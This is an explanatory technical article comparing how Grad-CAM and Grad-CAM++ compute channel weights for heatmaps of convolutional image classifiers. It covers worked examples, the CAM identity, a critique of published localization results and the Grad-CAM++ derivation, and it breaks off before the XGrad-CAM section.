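# How Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM weight feature-map channels

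## Feature maps, gradients and the heatmap formula

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier. Given a trained network, an image and a class such as "tiger cat", each method produces a heatmap, overlaid on the image, that is bright where the image contains evidence for that class. The methods work on convolutional neural networks, which process an image by sliding small learned filters over it, layer after layer. The network does not need to be retrained or changed.

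Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended an earlier method, class activation mapping or CAM, which works only for networks with one particular kind of final layer. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted heatmaps that cover whole objects, and all the objects when an image holds several of the same class. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, objected that nobody had justified the earlier formulas, and derived their own, XGrad-CAM, from two stated requirements. (The first two papers reached conferences a year after they first appeared, so later work often dates them 2017 and 2018.)

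All three methods multiply each feature map, a grid of numbers from inside the network, by a single weight and add the results. They differ only in the weights they use. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) sorts the whole CAM family by how methods choose these weights. Researchers are still proposing new ways to choose them. For example, *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) computes them from first and second derivatives and adapts them to each image.

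### What the last feature maps hold

At each position, a filter in a convolutional layer computes a weighted sum of the input values it covers. In the networks discussed here, a ReLU, the function max(x, 0), then replaces negative results with zero. Each filter therefore produces a two-dimensional grid of non-negative numbers, called activations. The grid is called a feature map or channel. VGG-16, a network used in all three papers' experiments, has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, each a grid of 14 × 14 positions.

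An activation is large where the filter's pattern is present. The network learns these patterns in training, and they range from edges and patches of colour in early layers to something closer to parts of objects, such as an ear or a wheel, in late ones. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it offers the best compromise between meaning and position. Earlier layers respond to less meaningful local detail, and the fully connected layers that follow in a network like VGG-16 discard the spatial arrangement. They also found that the heatmaps became progressively worse at earlier layers. The user picks the target layer, which is the layer whose feature maps go into the heatmap. PyPI's *grad-cam*, a Python package that implements all three methods, lists the last block or layer of the convolutional part as the common choice for VGG and for ResNet, another standard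 network.

The feature maps do not depend on the class. A photograph of a cat and a dog produces the same 512 feature maps whether the user asks about "cat" or "dog", so any difference between the two heatmaps comes from the weights.

### The class score

The layers after the target layer turn its feature maps into one number per class, called the class score or logit. A final softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

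Grad-CAM differentiates the class score before the softmax, called the logit. After the softmax, the probability of "cat" can rise because the score for "cat" went up or because the score for "dog" went down. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' derivative of the softmax output therefore includes the gradients of every other class's score, while the derivative of the logit includes only the gradient of the chosen class's score. Grad-CAM works with any differentiable output, and Selvaraju and colleagues also applied it to words in a caption and to answers about an image.

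### What a gradient measures

Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $S^c$ for the score of class $c$. The gradient with respect to that activation is

$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The gradient $g^k_{ij}$ is the change in the class score per unit of change in the activation, for a very small change, with every other activation in the layer held fixed. If $g^k_{ij} = 0.5$, then raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. A negative gradient means that more of the pattern at that spot would lower the score. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the gradients. Those for channel $k$ form a grid of the same shape as its feature map, called the gradient map.

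Two properties of gradients cause most of the problems discussed later. The first is that a gradient describes how the score changes only near the current activations. If ReLU is the only nonlinearity in the layers above, the score is a piecewise linear function of the feature maps, and $g^k_{ij}$ stays constant until some unit in those layers switches on or off. It may then take a quite different value. The gradient therefore does not reliably predict how removing an entire channel would change the score.

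A position can have a large gradient and an activation of zero. The class score would rise if the channel's pattern appeared there, but the pattern is absent. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers have separate weights for each grid position, so the gradients vary across a channel, and many of them may be at positions where the activation is zero. Any rule for reducing a gradient map to one number must specify how much those positions count.

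Differentiating the score with respect to the image's pixels instead of the feature maps gives a saliency map. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such maps as noisy, and notes that late feature maps tend to carry more information about the class than single pixels do. Selvaraju and colleagues also criticized pixel-level methods for producing nearly identical visualizations for the two classes in a picture of a cat and a dog.

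### From feature maps to a picture

The formula common to all three methods is

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of channel $k$ and $L_{ij}$ is the heatmap's value at position $(i,j)$. In words: multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results position by position, and set negative totals to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues gave a reason for the last step. They wanted only the features that push the score up, and they judged that negative positions probably belong to other classes. Without the ReLU their maps sometimes lit up more than the chosen class and located objects less well.

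Each channel has only one weight, which scales the whole feature map and cannot select part of it. If a channel responds to fur on both the cat and the dog, the same weight applies to both patches. Some related methods don't have this restriction. HiResCAM, for example, multiplies activations and gradients position by position, according to PyPI's list.

The result is still a 14 × 14 grid. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in new points by averaging their neighbours, enlarges it to the size of the image. Software then usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 by min-max normalization:

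$$L'_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} - \min L}{\max L - \min L}$$

The way a map is normalized can change results. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, studied maps that still contained negative values. Min-max normalization subtracts the lowest value, so a single very low value raises all the others and brightens the background. For one training method on a set of bird photographs, dividing by the maximum instead raised the average localization score from 60.58 to 65.37. They did not test gradient-based methods, and the ReLU in the formula above gives some protection. Suppose the weighted sums run from −0.1 to 0.4. A position with the value 0.1 becomes 0.4 under min-max normalization alone, and 0.25 if the ReLU is applied first. If the lowest value drops to −1.6, the result without the ReLU rises to 0.85, while the result with it stays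 at 0.25.

### Scale, ratios and signs

Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant does not change the final heatmap. The constant carries through the sum, the ReLU and the interpolation, then cancels in the normalization because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. This is why Selvaraju and colleagues could treat Grad-CAM as a generalization of CAM even though the two methods' weights differ by a factor of $Z$, the number of positions in a feature map (196 for VGG-16's last convolutional layer). They write that this constant ["gets normalized-out during visualization"].

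To see what changes the heatmap, suppose two channels have four positions each, with $A^1 = (4, 0, 2, 0)$ and $A^2 = (0, 4, 2, 0)$.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Weighted sum | After ReLU and normalization |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (4, 2, 3, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0.75, 0) |
| (10, 5) | (40, 20, 30, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0.75, 0) |
| (0.5, 1) | (2, 4, 3, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0.75, 0) |
| (1, −0.5) | (4, −2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0.25, 0) |

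Reversing the ratio of the weights moves the brightest point from the first position to the second. Making one weight negative removes the second position from the heatmap and dims the third, where the two channels overlap. Because activations are never negative, a channel with a negative weight can only darken the heatmap. If a rule forbids negative weights, no channel can darken it.

Selvaraju and colleagues negated the gradients, which flips the sign of every weight, to produce what they call counterfactual explanations. These maps highlight the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. In the last row of the table, flipping both signs leaves only the second position highlighted.

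The constant cancels only if it is the same for all channels, since a factor that varies from channel to channel changes the ratios between their weights. Normalization also makes faint and strong heatmaps both peak at 1, so a viewer cannot tell from the colours which image gave the stronger evidence. The Python library aitlas adds 0.0000001 to the divisor, which avoids a division by zero when the heatmap is blank but also dims a map whose largest value is about that small. The absolute size of the weights still matters for anyone who uses the values before normalization, as Fu and colleagues do when they compare a heatmap's total with the class score.

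### Notation

The three papers use different notation, most confusingly for alpha. In the Grad-CAM paper, alpha is the channel weight. In the Grad-CAM++ paper, the channel weight is $w$, and alpha is the pixel coefficient, a number that multiplies the gradient at one position before the gradients are summed. In the XGrad-CAM paper, Fu and colleagues use $w$ for channel weights in general and alpha for the ones XGrad-CAM assigns.

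| Quantity | Symbol | Selvaraju and colleagues | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | $A^k$ | $A^k$ | $A^k$ | $F^{lk}$ |
| Class score before the softmax | $S^c$ | $y^c$ | $S^c$ | $S_c$ |
| Channel weight | $w_k$ | $\alpha^c_k$ | $w^c_k$ | $w^k_c$ or $\alpha^k_c$ |
| Pixel coefficient | $\alpha^k_{ij}$ | none | $\alpha^{kc}_{ij}$ | $a^k_c(x,y)$ |
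| Positions per feature map | $Z$ | $Z$ | $Z$ | $Z$ |

The symbol $g^k_{ij}$ is shorthand for the derivative, which the papers write out in full. The Grad-CAM++ paper uses capital $Y^c$ first for the class score and later for the exponential of that score, $\exp(S^c)$. The weights $w_k$ depend on both the class and the image, although neither appears in the symbol.

### Three rules for one number

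| Method | Source | Weight of a channel, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Selvaraju and colleagues, 2016 | The plain mean of the channel's gradients |
| Grad-CAM++ | Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2017 | A sum of the channel's positive gradients, each multiplied by its own coefficient |
| XGrad-CAM | Fu and colleagues, 2020 | A mean of the channel's gradients in which each position counts in proportion to its activation |

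All three rules start from the same gradient map, so the choice between them depends on what the weight is for. Research on explaining neural networks distinguishes two meanings of "importance", which *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates with two investments. The second returns about ten times as much per unit of money as the first, and an investor deciding where to put the next dollar should look at that rate. But if the investor had put a hundred times as much into the first, someone explaining the final sum would have to attribute most of it to the first.

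A gradient is a rate: it measures how much the output changes per unit of input. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that a rate and a contribution have different units, since a contribution is measured in units of output alone. Multiplying a rate by the amount of input gives a contribution, and the heatmap formula already does this when it multiplies $w_k$ by the activations. If the gradient is the same at every position of a channel and stays the same as the channel's activations shrink to zero, defining the weight as a rate or by contribution gives the same result.

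When the gradients vary across a channel's positions, their mean can misrepresent how much the channel contributes to the class score. For example, suppose a channel has two positions, with activations (3, 0) and gradients (1, −1), and the score is linear in the activations. The mean gradient is zero, so a plain average drops the channel from the heatmap, even though setting the channel to zero would lower the score by 3. A different average can fix this case, but no average helps when every gradient is zero. If a score depends on a single activation $A$ as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A)$, the gradient at $A = 2$ is zero, although removing the activation lowers the score from 1 to 0.

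Many authors call the rate of change given by the gradient "sensitivity", but Fu and colleagues use the word for a requirement about contribution, that a channel's total in the heatmap should equal the fall in the class score when the channel is set to zero. Each channel gets only one weight, which raises the question of whether that weight should capture how strongly the class score reacts to the channel or how much the channel contributed to the score.

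## Grad-CAM: averaging the gradients over each channel

Grad-CAM's weight for a channel is the mean of its gradient map:

$$w_k^{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}$$

Averaging the gradients generalizes CAM. In networks that CAM handles, every gradient in a channel has the same value, so the mean works equally well as a rate of change and as a measure of the channel's contribution. In a network like VGG-16, the gradients vary, and the mean is harder to justify.

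### Global average pooling and CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks that end in global average pooling (GAP) and a single linear layer. GAP replaces each feature map by the mean of its $Z$ values, so 512 feature maps become 512 numbers. The linear layer multiplies each number by a learned weight $w_k$, one per channel and class, and adds the results:

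$$S^c = \sum_k w_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

A linear layer normally adds a constant too, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on classification.

The order of the two sums does not matter. Adding up the channels first and the positions second gives

$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M$ is the class activation map. It comes from the heatmap formula without the ReLU, with the learned weights as channel weights. Because the mean of $M$ equals the class score, position $(i,j)$ adds exactly $M_{ij}/Z$ to the score.

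The two channels used earlier, $A^1 = (4, 0, 2, 0)$ and $A^2 = (0, 4, 2, 0)$, have learned weights 1 and 0.5. Both channels have a mean of 1.5, so the score is 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. The class activation map is (4, 2, 3, 0), and its mean is also 2.25.

Zhou and colleagues expected average pooling to produce better maps than max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each feature map. They reasoned that a network can raise the average by responding to every part of an object, while one strong response is enough to raise the maximum. When they trained GoogLeNet both ways, the classification errors were similar, at 35.0% for average pooling and 35.6% for max pooling. Average pooling had the lower error in locating objects, 56.40% against 57.78%.

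VGG-16 does not end in this way, so to apply CAM to it, Zhou and colleagues replaced everything after the last convolutional layer with a new 1,024-channel convolutional layer, GAP and a linear layer. They then fine-tuned the result on 1.3 million images. The top-1 classification error, the share of images whose top-ranked class is wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The heatmaps also explain the rebuilt network, which may not be the one the user wanted to understand.

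### The CAM identity

Grad-CAM computes the same weights from gradients instead of reading them from the linear layer. The derivation takes three steps and uses $F^k$, the pooled value of channel $k$, which is the mean of its activations.

The score is $\sum_k w_k F^k$, so its derivative with respect to $F^k$ is $w_k$. Raising one activation by a small amount raises the mean of $Z$ activations by $1/Z$ of that amount, so the derivative of $F^k$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $1/Z$. The chain rule multiplies the two:

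$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial F^k}\cdot\frac{\partial F^k}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

Neither the position nor the activations appear on the right-hand side. Every gradient in channel $k$ therefore equals $w_k/Z$, and so does their mean:

$$w_k^{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{w_k}{Z} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ is the same for all channels, it cancels when software normalizes the heatmap. In the example, the gradients are 0.25 at all four positions of the first channel and 0.125 at all four positions of the second, including the positions where the activation is zero. Averaging them gives Grad-CAM weights of 0.25 and 0.125, which have the same 2:1 ratio as the learned weights.

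In a workshop paper, Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that CAM's weights are "precisely" Grad-CAM's wherever CAM applies. Whether the factor $Z$ appears depends on how the pooling is defined. Zhou and colleagues define the pooled value as a sum, so each gradient equals $w_k$. A constant added by the linear layer does not change the gradients, because its derivative is zero.

The identity holds only when the target layer feeds directly into GAP and a single linear layer follows. ResNets end this way, so Grad-CAM at a ResNet's last block gives CAM's weights without rebuilding the network. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that one can regard CAM itself as a gradient-based method. At earlier layers, convolutions and ReLUs lie between the target layer and the pooling, and the gradients generally vary across positions again. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a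 200-layer ResNet, the maps located a cat and a dog correctly at the last set of blocks but failed at earlier sets with a different spatial resolution.

The identity also holds for rules other than the mean. When every gradient in a channel equals $w_k/Z$, so do the maximum, the median and any weighted average whose weights add up to one. All of these rules generalize CAM in the same sense as Grad-CAM does. They give different results only when the gradients vary within a channel, and the identity gives no reason to prefer one rule over another in that case.

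### Networks with fully connected layers

VGG-16 is such a network. After its last convolutional layer, it keeps the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block, which reduces every 14 × 14 feature map to 7 × 7. It then feeds the remaining 25,088 numbers (512 channels times 49 positions) into the fully connected layers. These layers have separate weights for each position, so the gradients vary across a channel.

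The 2 × 2 pooling also sets many gradients to zero, because a small change in an activation that is not the largest in its block does not affect later layers. Of the 196 gradients in a channel, at most 49 are non-zero. Dividing by 196 instead of 49 shrinks all the weights equally, so it does not affect the heatmap. Each channel's relative weight depends on the sum of its non-zero gradients, in which positive and negative values can cancel.

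Selvaraju and colleagues describe their weight as a "partial linearization" of the part of the network above the target layer. The journal version of their paper explains that computing the gradients amounts to multiplying together the weight matrices of the upper layers and the derivatives of their activation functions. In VGG-16, three fully connected layers with weight matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ follow the pooling. If diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ record which ReLUs are on (1) or off (0), the derivatives of all class scores with respect to the pooled activations are

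$$W_3\, D_2\, W_2\, D_1\, W_1$$

The row of this matrix for class $c$ contains one slope for each of the 25,088 inputs. Together the slopes form a linearization of the score, describing the linear piece that applies near the current activations. The linearization is partial because it leaves out the layers below the target layer. Averaging then reduces each channel's slopes to a single number.

That number has a simple interpretation. If every activation in channel $k$ rises by a small amount $\delta$, the class score changes by

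$$\delta\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} = \delta\, Z\, w_k^{\text{Grad-CAM}}$$

Up to the factor $Z$, Grad-CAM's weight is therefore the rate at which the score rises when every activation in the channel increases by the same amount. This adds as much where the pattern is absent as where it is strong, whereas removing the channel lowers each activation by its current value. The mean gradient is a natural summary of the effect of a uniform increase, and it is the single number closest to the channel's gradients in squared error, but neither fact shows that it measures what the channel contributed to this image's score.

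Selvaraju and colleagues give neither argument. They write that the weight "captures the 'importance'" of a feature map, and add in a footnote that averaging the gradients worked better than taking their maximum. Fu and colleagues complained that Grad-CAM was inspired by CAM, with no explanation of why the weight should be the average of the gradients. That complaint is fair for VGG-16, the network in Selvaraju and colleagues' main localization test, but too harsh for GAP networks, where the identity explains the choice.

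*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) makes a stronger objection, using a network with one fully connected layer after its feature maps. In this network the gradients are that layer's weights. Grad-CAM averages all the weights for a channel, although the network never uses their average, and the resulting map can highlight places that did not raise the class score.

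For example, suppose a single channel has two positions with activations (2, 4), and the fully connected layer gives them weights 1 and −0.4. The score is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The mean gradient is 0.3, so the Grad-CAM heatmap is (0.6, 1.2). Its brightest point is the second position, which lowered the score by 1.6.

The error in this example comes from having one weight per channel, so averaging the gradients differently would not fix it. Any positive weight makes the second position brighter, and any negative weight leaves the heatmap blank. Using the mean causes a different kind of error, in which a channel gets too much or too little weight relative to other channels.

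Selvaraju and colleagues also used the weights without a heatmap. They labelled the channels of a VGG-16 trained to recognize scenes, using an existing technique that names the concept each channel responds to, and then listed the five channels with the highest weights and the five with the lowest. For an image classified as "book-store", the highest included "book" and "shelf", and the lowest included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". This suggests that both the size and the sign of the mean gradient are informative. The evidence is a set of examples, though, and some were less successful. For "elevator door", the list left out doors because the channels that detect them did not match the concept closely enough to receive a name.

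### The localization test

In their main numerical test, Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well heatmaps locate objects in the validation images of ILSVRC-15, the 2015 ImageNet competition. The networks they tested date from 2012 to 2014, so the error rates are now of historical interest, but *One Size Doesn't Fit All* still describes Grad-CAM as a standard baseline.

For each class the network predicted, the Grad-CAM paper computed a heatmap, kept the positions above 15% of its maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected segment. The network was trained without any boxes. The competition counts an answer as correct only if the class is right and the box overlaps the annotated one by at least half, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Top-1 error considers only the network's top prediction, while top-5 error accepts a correct answer among its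 top five.

| Method | Network | Top-1 localization error (%) | Top-5 localization error (%) | Top-1 classification error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM | VGG-16 rebuilt with GAP | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Pixel gradients | VGG-16 | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| c-MWP | VGG-16 | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 |

The c-MWP method traces the most influential units down through the network using probabilities instead of gradients. Grad-CAM clearly beat both c-MWP and the pixel gradients. Compared with CAM, its top-1 error was 0.69 points lower, but its top-5 error was 1.27 points higher.

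Grad-CAM's top-1 advantage comes from classification. CAM's rebuilt network misclassified about 3 percentage points more images, and each misclassified image counts as a localization failure wherever the box falls. Among correctly classified images, Grad-CAM drew a correct box for 62.5% (43.49 out of 69.62) and CAM for 64.3% (42.80 out of 66.60). For the top five guesses, the figures are 60.1% and 62.5%. Grad-CAM has the practical advantage of keeping the network's accuracy, because it does not change the network, but these results are not evidence that its maps locate objects better.

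The CAM and Grad-CAM rows differ mainly in the network, so the test does not compare two ways of weighting channels. On the rebuilt network, the CAM identity makes the two sets of weights proportional, and on the original VGG-16, CAM cannot be computed. The rows also differ in the threshold, since Zhou and colleagues, whose published figures match the CAM row, kept positions above 20% of the maximum.

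GoogLeNet already ends in GAP, so by the identity, CAM and Grad-CAM should have the same errors on it. Wizwand's *Weakly-supervised Localization on ILSVRC 2015 (val)*, a collection of published benchmark results, lists 60.09% and 49.34% for both methods. However, these figures already appear in Zhou and colleagues' paper, so the matching results may not come from separate runs. For AlexNet, an older network with fully connected layers, the site lists a top-1 error of 68.3% for Grad-CAM. Zhou and colleagues reported 67.19% for CAM on a rebuilt AlexNet, even though the rebuilding had raised its classification error from 42.6% to 51.1%.

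Two other comparisons favoured Grad-CAM more clearly. Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps as starting points for training a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. Replacing CAM's maps with Grad-CAM's from an ordinary VGG-16 raised the overlap with the correct regions from 44.6 to 49.6 on the PASCAL VOC 2012 images. They also masked patches of 2,510 PASCAL VOC 2007 images and recorded how much the score changed. The rank correlation between those changes and the heatmap was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean that both put the patches in the same order. Even Grad-CAM's heatmaps therefore agreed only weakly with the measured effects of masking.

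### Ablations of the rule

The appendix to the Grad-CAM paper comes closer to testing the weighting itself. Selvaraju and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and repeated the localization test. They used a single crop of each image instead of ten, which is why the unchanged method has a top-1 error of 59.65% here.

| Version | Top-1 localization error (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
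| Grad-CAM unchanged | 59.65 | |
| No final ReLU | 74.98 | +15.33 |
| Maximum of the gradients instead of the mean | 59.96 | +0.31 |
| Mean of the gradients' absolute values | 58.19 | −1.46 |
| Guided ReLU in the backward pass | 59.14 | −0.51 |
| Deconvolution ReLU in the backward pass | 83.95 | +24.30 |

Grad-CAM applies a final ReLU to the weighted sum of the channels and CAM does not, so even in a GAP network their raw maps differ wherever the sum is negative. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the evidence the ReLU keeps as pixels whose intensity should increase to raise the score. This description fits gradients better than heatmap values, because a channel adds nothing to the heatmap where its pattern is absent, even if more of the pattern would raise the score.

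The Grad-CAM paper attributes the 15-point rise in error without the ReLU to confusion between several classes in an image. This can't fully explain the rise, since most ImageNet images contain only one class, as the same appendix notes. Negative values are also below 15% of a positive maximum, so a threshold on the raw map would discard them with or without the ReLU. Min-max rescaling before the threshold would change this. With weighted sums from −0.1 to 0.4, as in the earlier example, zero becomes 0.2, which is above the threshold, and the box grows to include empty background. The paper does not describe the rescaling in this test, but it is a likely cause of much of the rise in error.

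Taking the largest gradient in each channel instead of the mean raised the error by only 0.31 points. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the maximum is less robust to noise. The difference is small considering how much the two rules can disagree. A channel with one large positive gradient and many negative ones gets a positive weight from the maximum and possibly a negative one from the mean. Either the two rules rank the channels mostly alike in VGG-16, or a box around the largest bright segment changes little when the weights change.

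Averaging the absolute values of the gradients gave the lowest error in the table. This makes every weight non-negative, so a channel whose pattern is evidence against the class brightens the heatmap as much as one whose pattern is evidence for it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the signs anyway, because the maps looked slightly worse without them and the test does not fully measure whether a map separates one class from another. When an image has only one object, a map that highlights any object will do well. Their reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to the other small differences in the table, including the mean's 0.31-point advantage.

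The last two versions change how gradients pass back through each ReLU. Normally a gradient passes if the unit was on in the forward pass. The deconvolution version ignores whether the unit was on and lets through only positive gradients. The guided version lets a gradient through only if it is positive and the unit was on.

The deconvolution version raised the error to 83.95%, and Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that negative gradients carry important information about the class. The guided version is evidence against that, at least for localization, because it also blocks negative gradients and its error was slightly lower than that of the unchanged method. The two versions differ only in that the deconvolution version lets gradients through units that were off, so this is the more likely cause of its higher error. Selvaraju and colleagues do show an example in which the guided maps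 separated the cat from the dog less well, which supports their conclusion about class information, but they did not measure this.

Later work tested a simpler change than either of these versions, setting negative gradients to zero at the target layer just before averaging. Most of the images contain a single object, so the ablations cannot show how averaging performs on images with several objects, where the Grad-CAM++ paper claims it fails.

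## Grad-CAM++: how the higher-order weights are derived

Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradients over every position, including those where the channel's pattern is absent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues objected that this favours channels whose patterns cover a large area. Their alternative, Grad-CAM++, multiplies each positive gradient by its own coefficient and adds up the results. In the form that most software uses, the weight is

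$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})}{2 + g^k_{ij}\,T_k}, \qquad T_k = \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}$$

where $T_k$ is the total of the channel's activations, and $(a,b)$ is a second pair of labels for positions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reached this formula from one that contains second and third derivatives, which is why people describe Grad-CAM++ as using higher-order gradients. The derivation has several errors, and the final formula only partly solves the problem that motivated it.

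### The footprint example

Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical network that detects whether an object is present. It has three feature maps of 80 positions each. An activation is 1 where the channel's pattern occurs and 0 elsewhere. The patterns cover 15, 4 and 2 positions, and the gradient is also 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere.

Grad-CAM weights each channel by its mean gradient, which gives 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. If the three patches do not overlap, their brightness after normalization is 1, 0.27 and 0.13, so the smallest patch nearly vanishes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expect this to happen in real images with several objects of the same class. Objects seen from different angles may activate different channels over areas of different sizes, and the channels with small active areas fade from the heatmap.

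Grad-CAM++ is meant to give the three channels equal weight. In the example, a coefficient of one divided by the number of active positions achieves this. The first channel's weight becomes 15 × 1/15 = 1, and the other two weights also come to 1.

The criticism of Grad-CAM is fair in this example. If the class score is the sum of the activations at the 21 active positions, removing any one of them lowers the score by 1, so they should all be equally bright. However, the example depends on the gradient being zero wherever the pattern is absent. In a network with global average pooling (GAP), the gradient is the same at every position of a channel, so three channels with the same learned weight get the same Grad-CAM weight, however many positions each one activates. The problem can arise in VGG-16 but not at the last block of a ResNet.

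Real gradients are not all 0 or 1, so counting active positions does not give a general rule. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried to derive one from the CAM equation.

### From the CAM equation to third derivatives

With pooling defined as a sum, the CAM equation makes the class score a weighted sum of the channel totals:

$$Y = \sum_k w_k\, T_k$$

The letter $Y$ leaves open whether the score is the logit $S^c$ or some function of it. Grad-CAM++ defines the channel weight as

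$$w_k = \sum_{a,b} \alpha^k_{ab}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ab}}\Big)$$

and the task is to find the pixel coefficients $\alpha^k_{ab}$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues substitute this definition into the CAM equation, leaving out the ReLU until the end:

$$Y = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{a,b} \alpha^k_{ab}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ab}}\Big)\, T_k$$

They then differentiate both sides with respect to a single activation, $A^k_{ij}$. Write $Y'$, $Y''$ and $Y'''$ for the first, second and third derivatives with respect to that activation. The total $T_k$ contains $A^k_{ij}$ once, so its derivative is 1, which leaves the sum in brackets. Differentiating the gradient at position $(i,j)$ gives a second term:

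$$Y' = \sum_{a,b} \alpha^k_{ab}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ab}} + T_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}\,Y''$$

The sum over all positions is still in the way, so they differentiate again. The sum contributes $\alpha^k_{ij} Y''$. By the product rule, the other term contributes a second $\alpha^k_{ij} Y''$ along with a third derivative:

$$Y'' = 2\,\alpha^k_{ij}\,Y'' + T_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}\,Y'''$$

Only one unknown coefficient is left, and solving for it gives

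$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{Y''}{2\,Y'' + T_k\,Y'''}$$

### Why the exponential is needed

This formula does not work if $Y$ is the logit. In a GAP network the logit is linear in the feature maps, so its second and third derivatives are zero and the coefficient is 0/0. VGG-16's logit is piecewise linear, so the coefficient is also 0/0 except at points where a unit switches on or off and the derivatives do not exist. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) wrongly describes the higher derivatives as "stable and positive" when the logit is a linear combination of the feature maps.

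Chattopadhyay and colleagues require only that $Y$ be a smooth function, meaning one that they can differentiate repeatedly, and they choose $Y = \exp(S^c)$. If $S^c$ is piecewise linear with gradient $g$ at position $(i,j)$, each differentiation of the exponential multiplies it by $g$:

$$Y' = e^{S^c} g, \qquad Y'' = e^{S^c} g^2, \qquad Y''' = e^{S^c} g^3$$

The exponential cancels from the coefficient, and so does $g^2$ wherever the gradient is not zero:

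$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2\,(g^k_{ij})^2 + T_k\,(g^k_{ij})^3} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij}\,T_k}$$

Where the gradient is zero, implementations set the coefficient to zero. Any other value would give the same result, because the coefficient is multiplied by the gradient.

The channel weight multiplies each coefficient by $\partial Y/\partial A^k_{ij} = e^{S^c} g^k_{ij}$, so one factor of $e^{S^c}$ remains. This factor is the same for all channels and cancels in normalization, so the formula at the start of this section omits it. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, recommend omitting it because exponentials grow so fast that they can cause numerical problems.

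The final formula uses only the activations and the first derivatives, so Grad-CAM++, like Grad-CAM, needs just one forward and one backward pass. Nishankar and colleagues timed both methods on eight networks, and Grad-CAM++ averaged 24.0 milliseconds per image compared with 26.5 for Grad-CAM, so the extra arithmetic adds practically no time.

The name "higher-order" is therefore misleading. *MalariAI* (2026), which applies Grad-CAM++ to malaria parasites in blood smears, defines the second- and third-order gradients as the square and cube of the ordinary gradient. These powers differ from the higher derivatives: if $S^c = 3A$, the squared gradient is 9 and the second derivative is 0. The powers can replace the derivatives only when the logit passes through an exponential, as *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* points out.

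The logit must also be piecewise linear. Otherwise the second derivative of $Y$ is $e^{S^c}(g^2 + S'')$, where $S''$ is the logit's own second derivative, and the third derivative has further terms that one backward pass does not supply. In a piecewise linear network, the squares and cubes add no information about the network beyond its first gradients, because all the curvature comes from the exponential that Chattopadhyay and colleagues added.

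The Grad-CAM++ paper also gives the derivatives for a softmax output, which is smooth too. Because the softmax depends on every class's score, a single backward pass from the chosen class's logit is not enough to compute them.

### How far the rule generalizes Grad-CAM

If every coefficient equals $1/Z$ and the gradients do not pass through a ReLU, the weighted sum becomes the mean gradient, which is Grad-CAM's channel weight. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore describe Grad-CAM++ as loosely a generalization of Grad-CAM.

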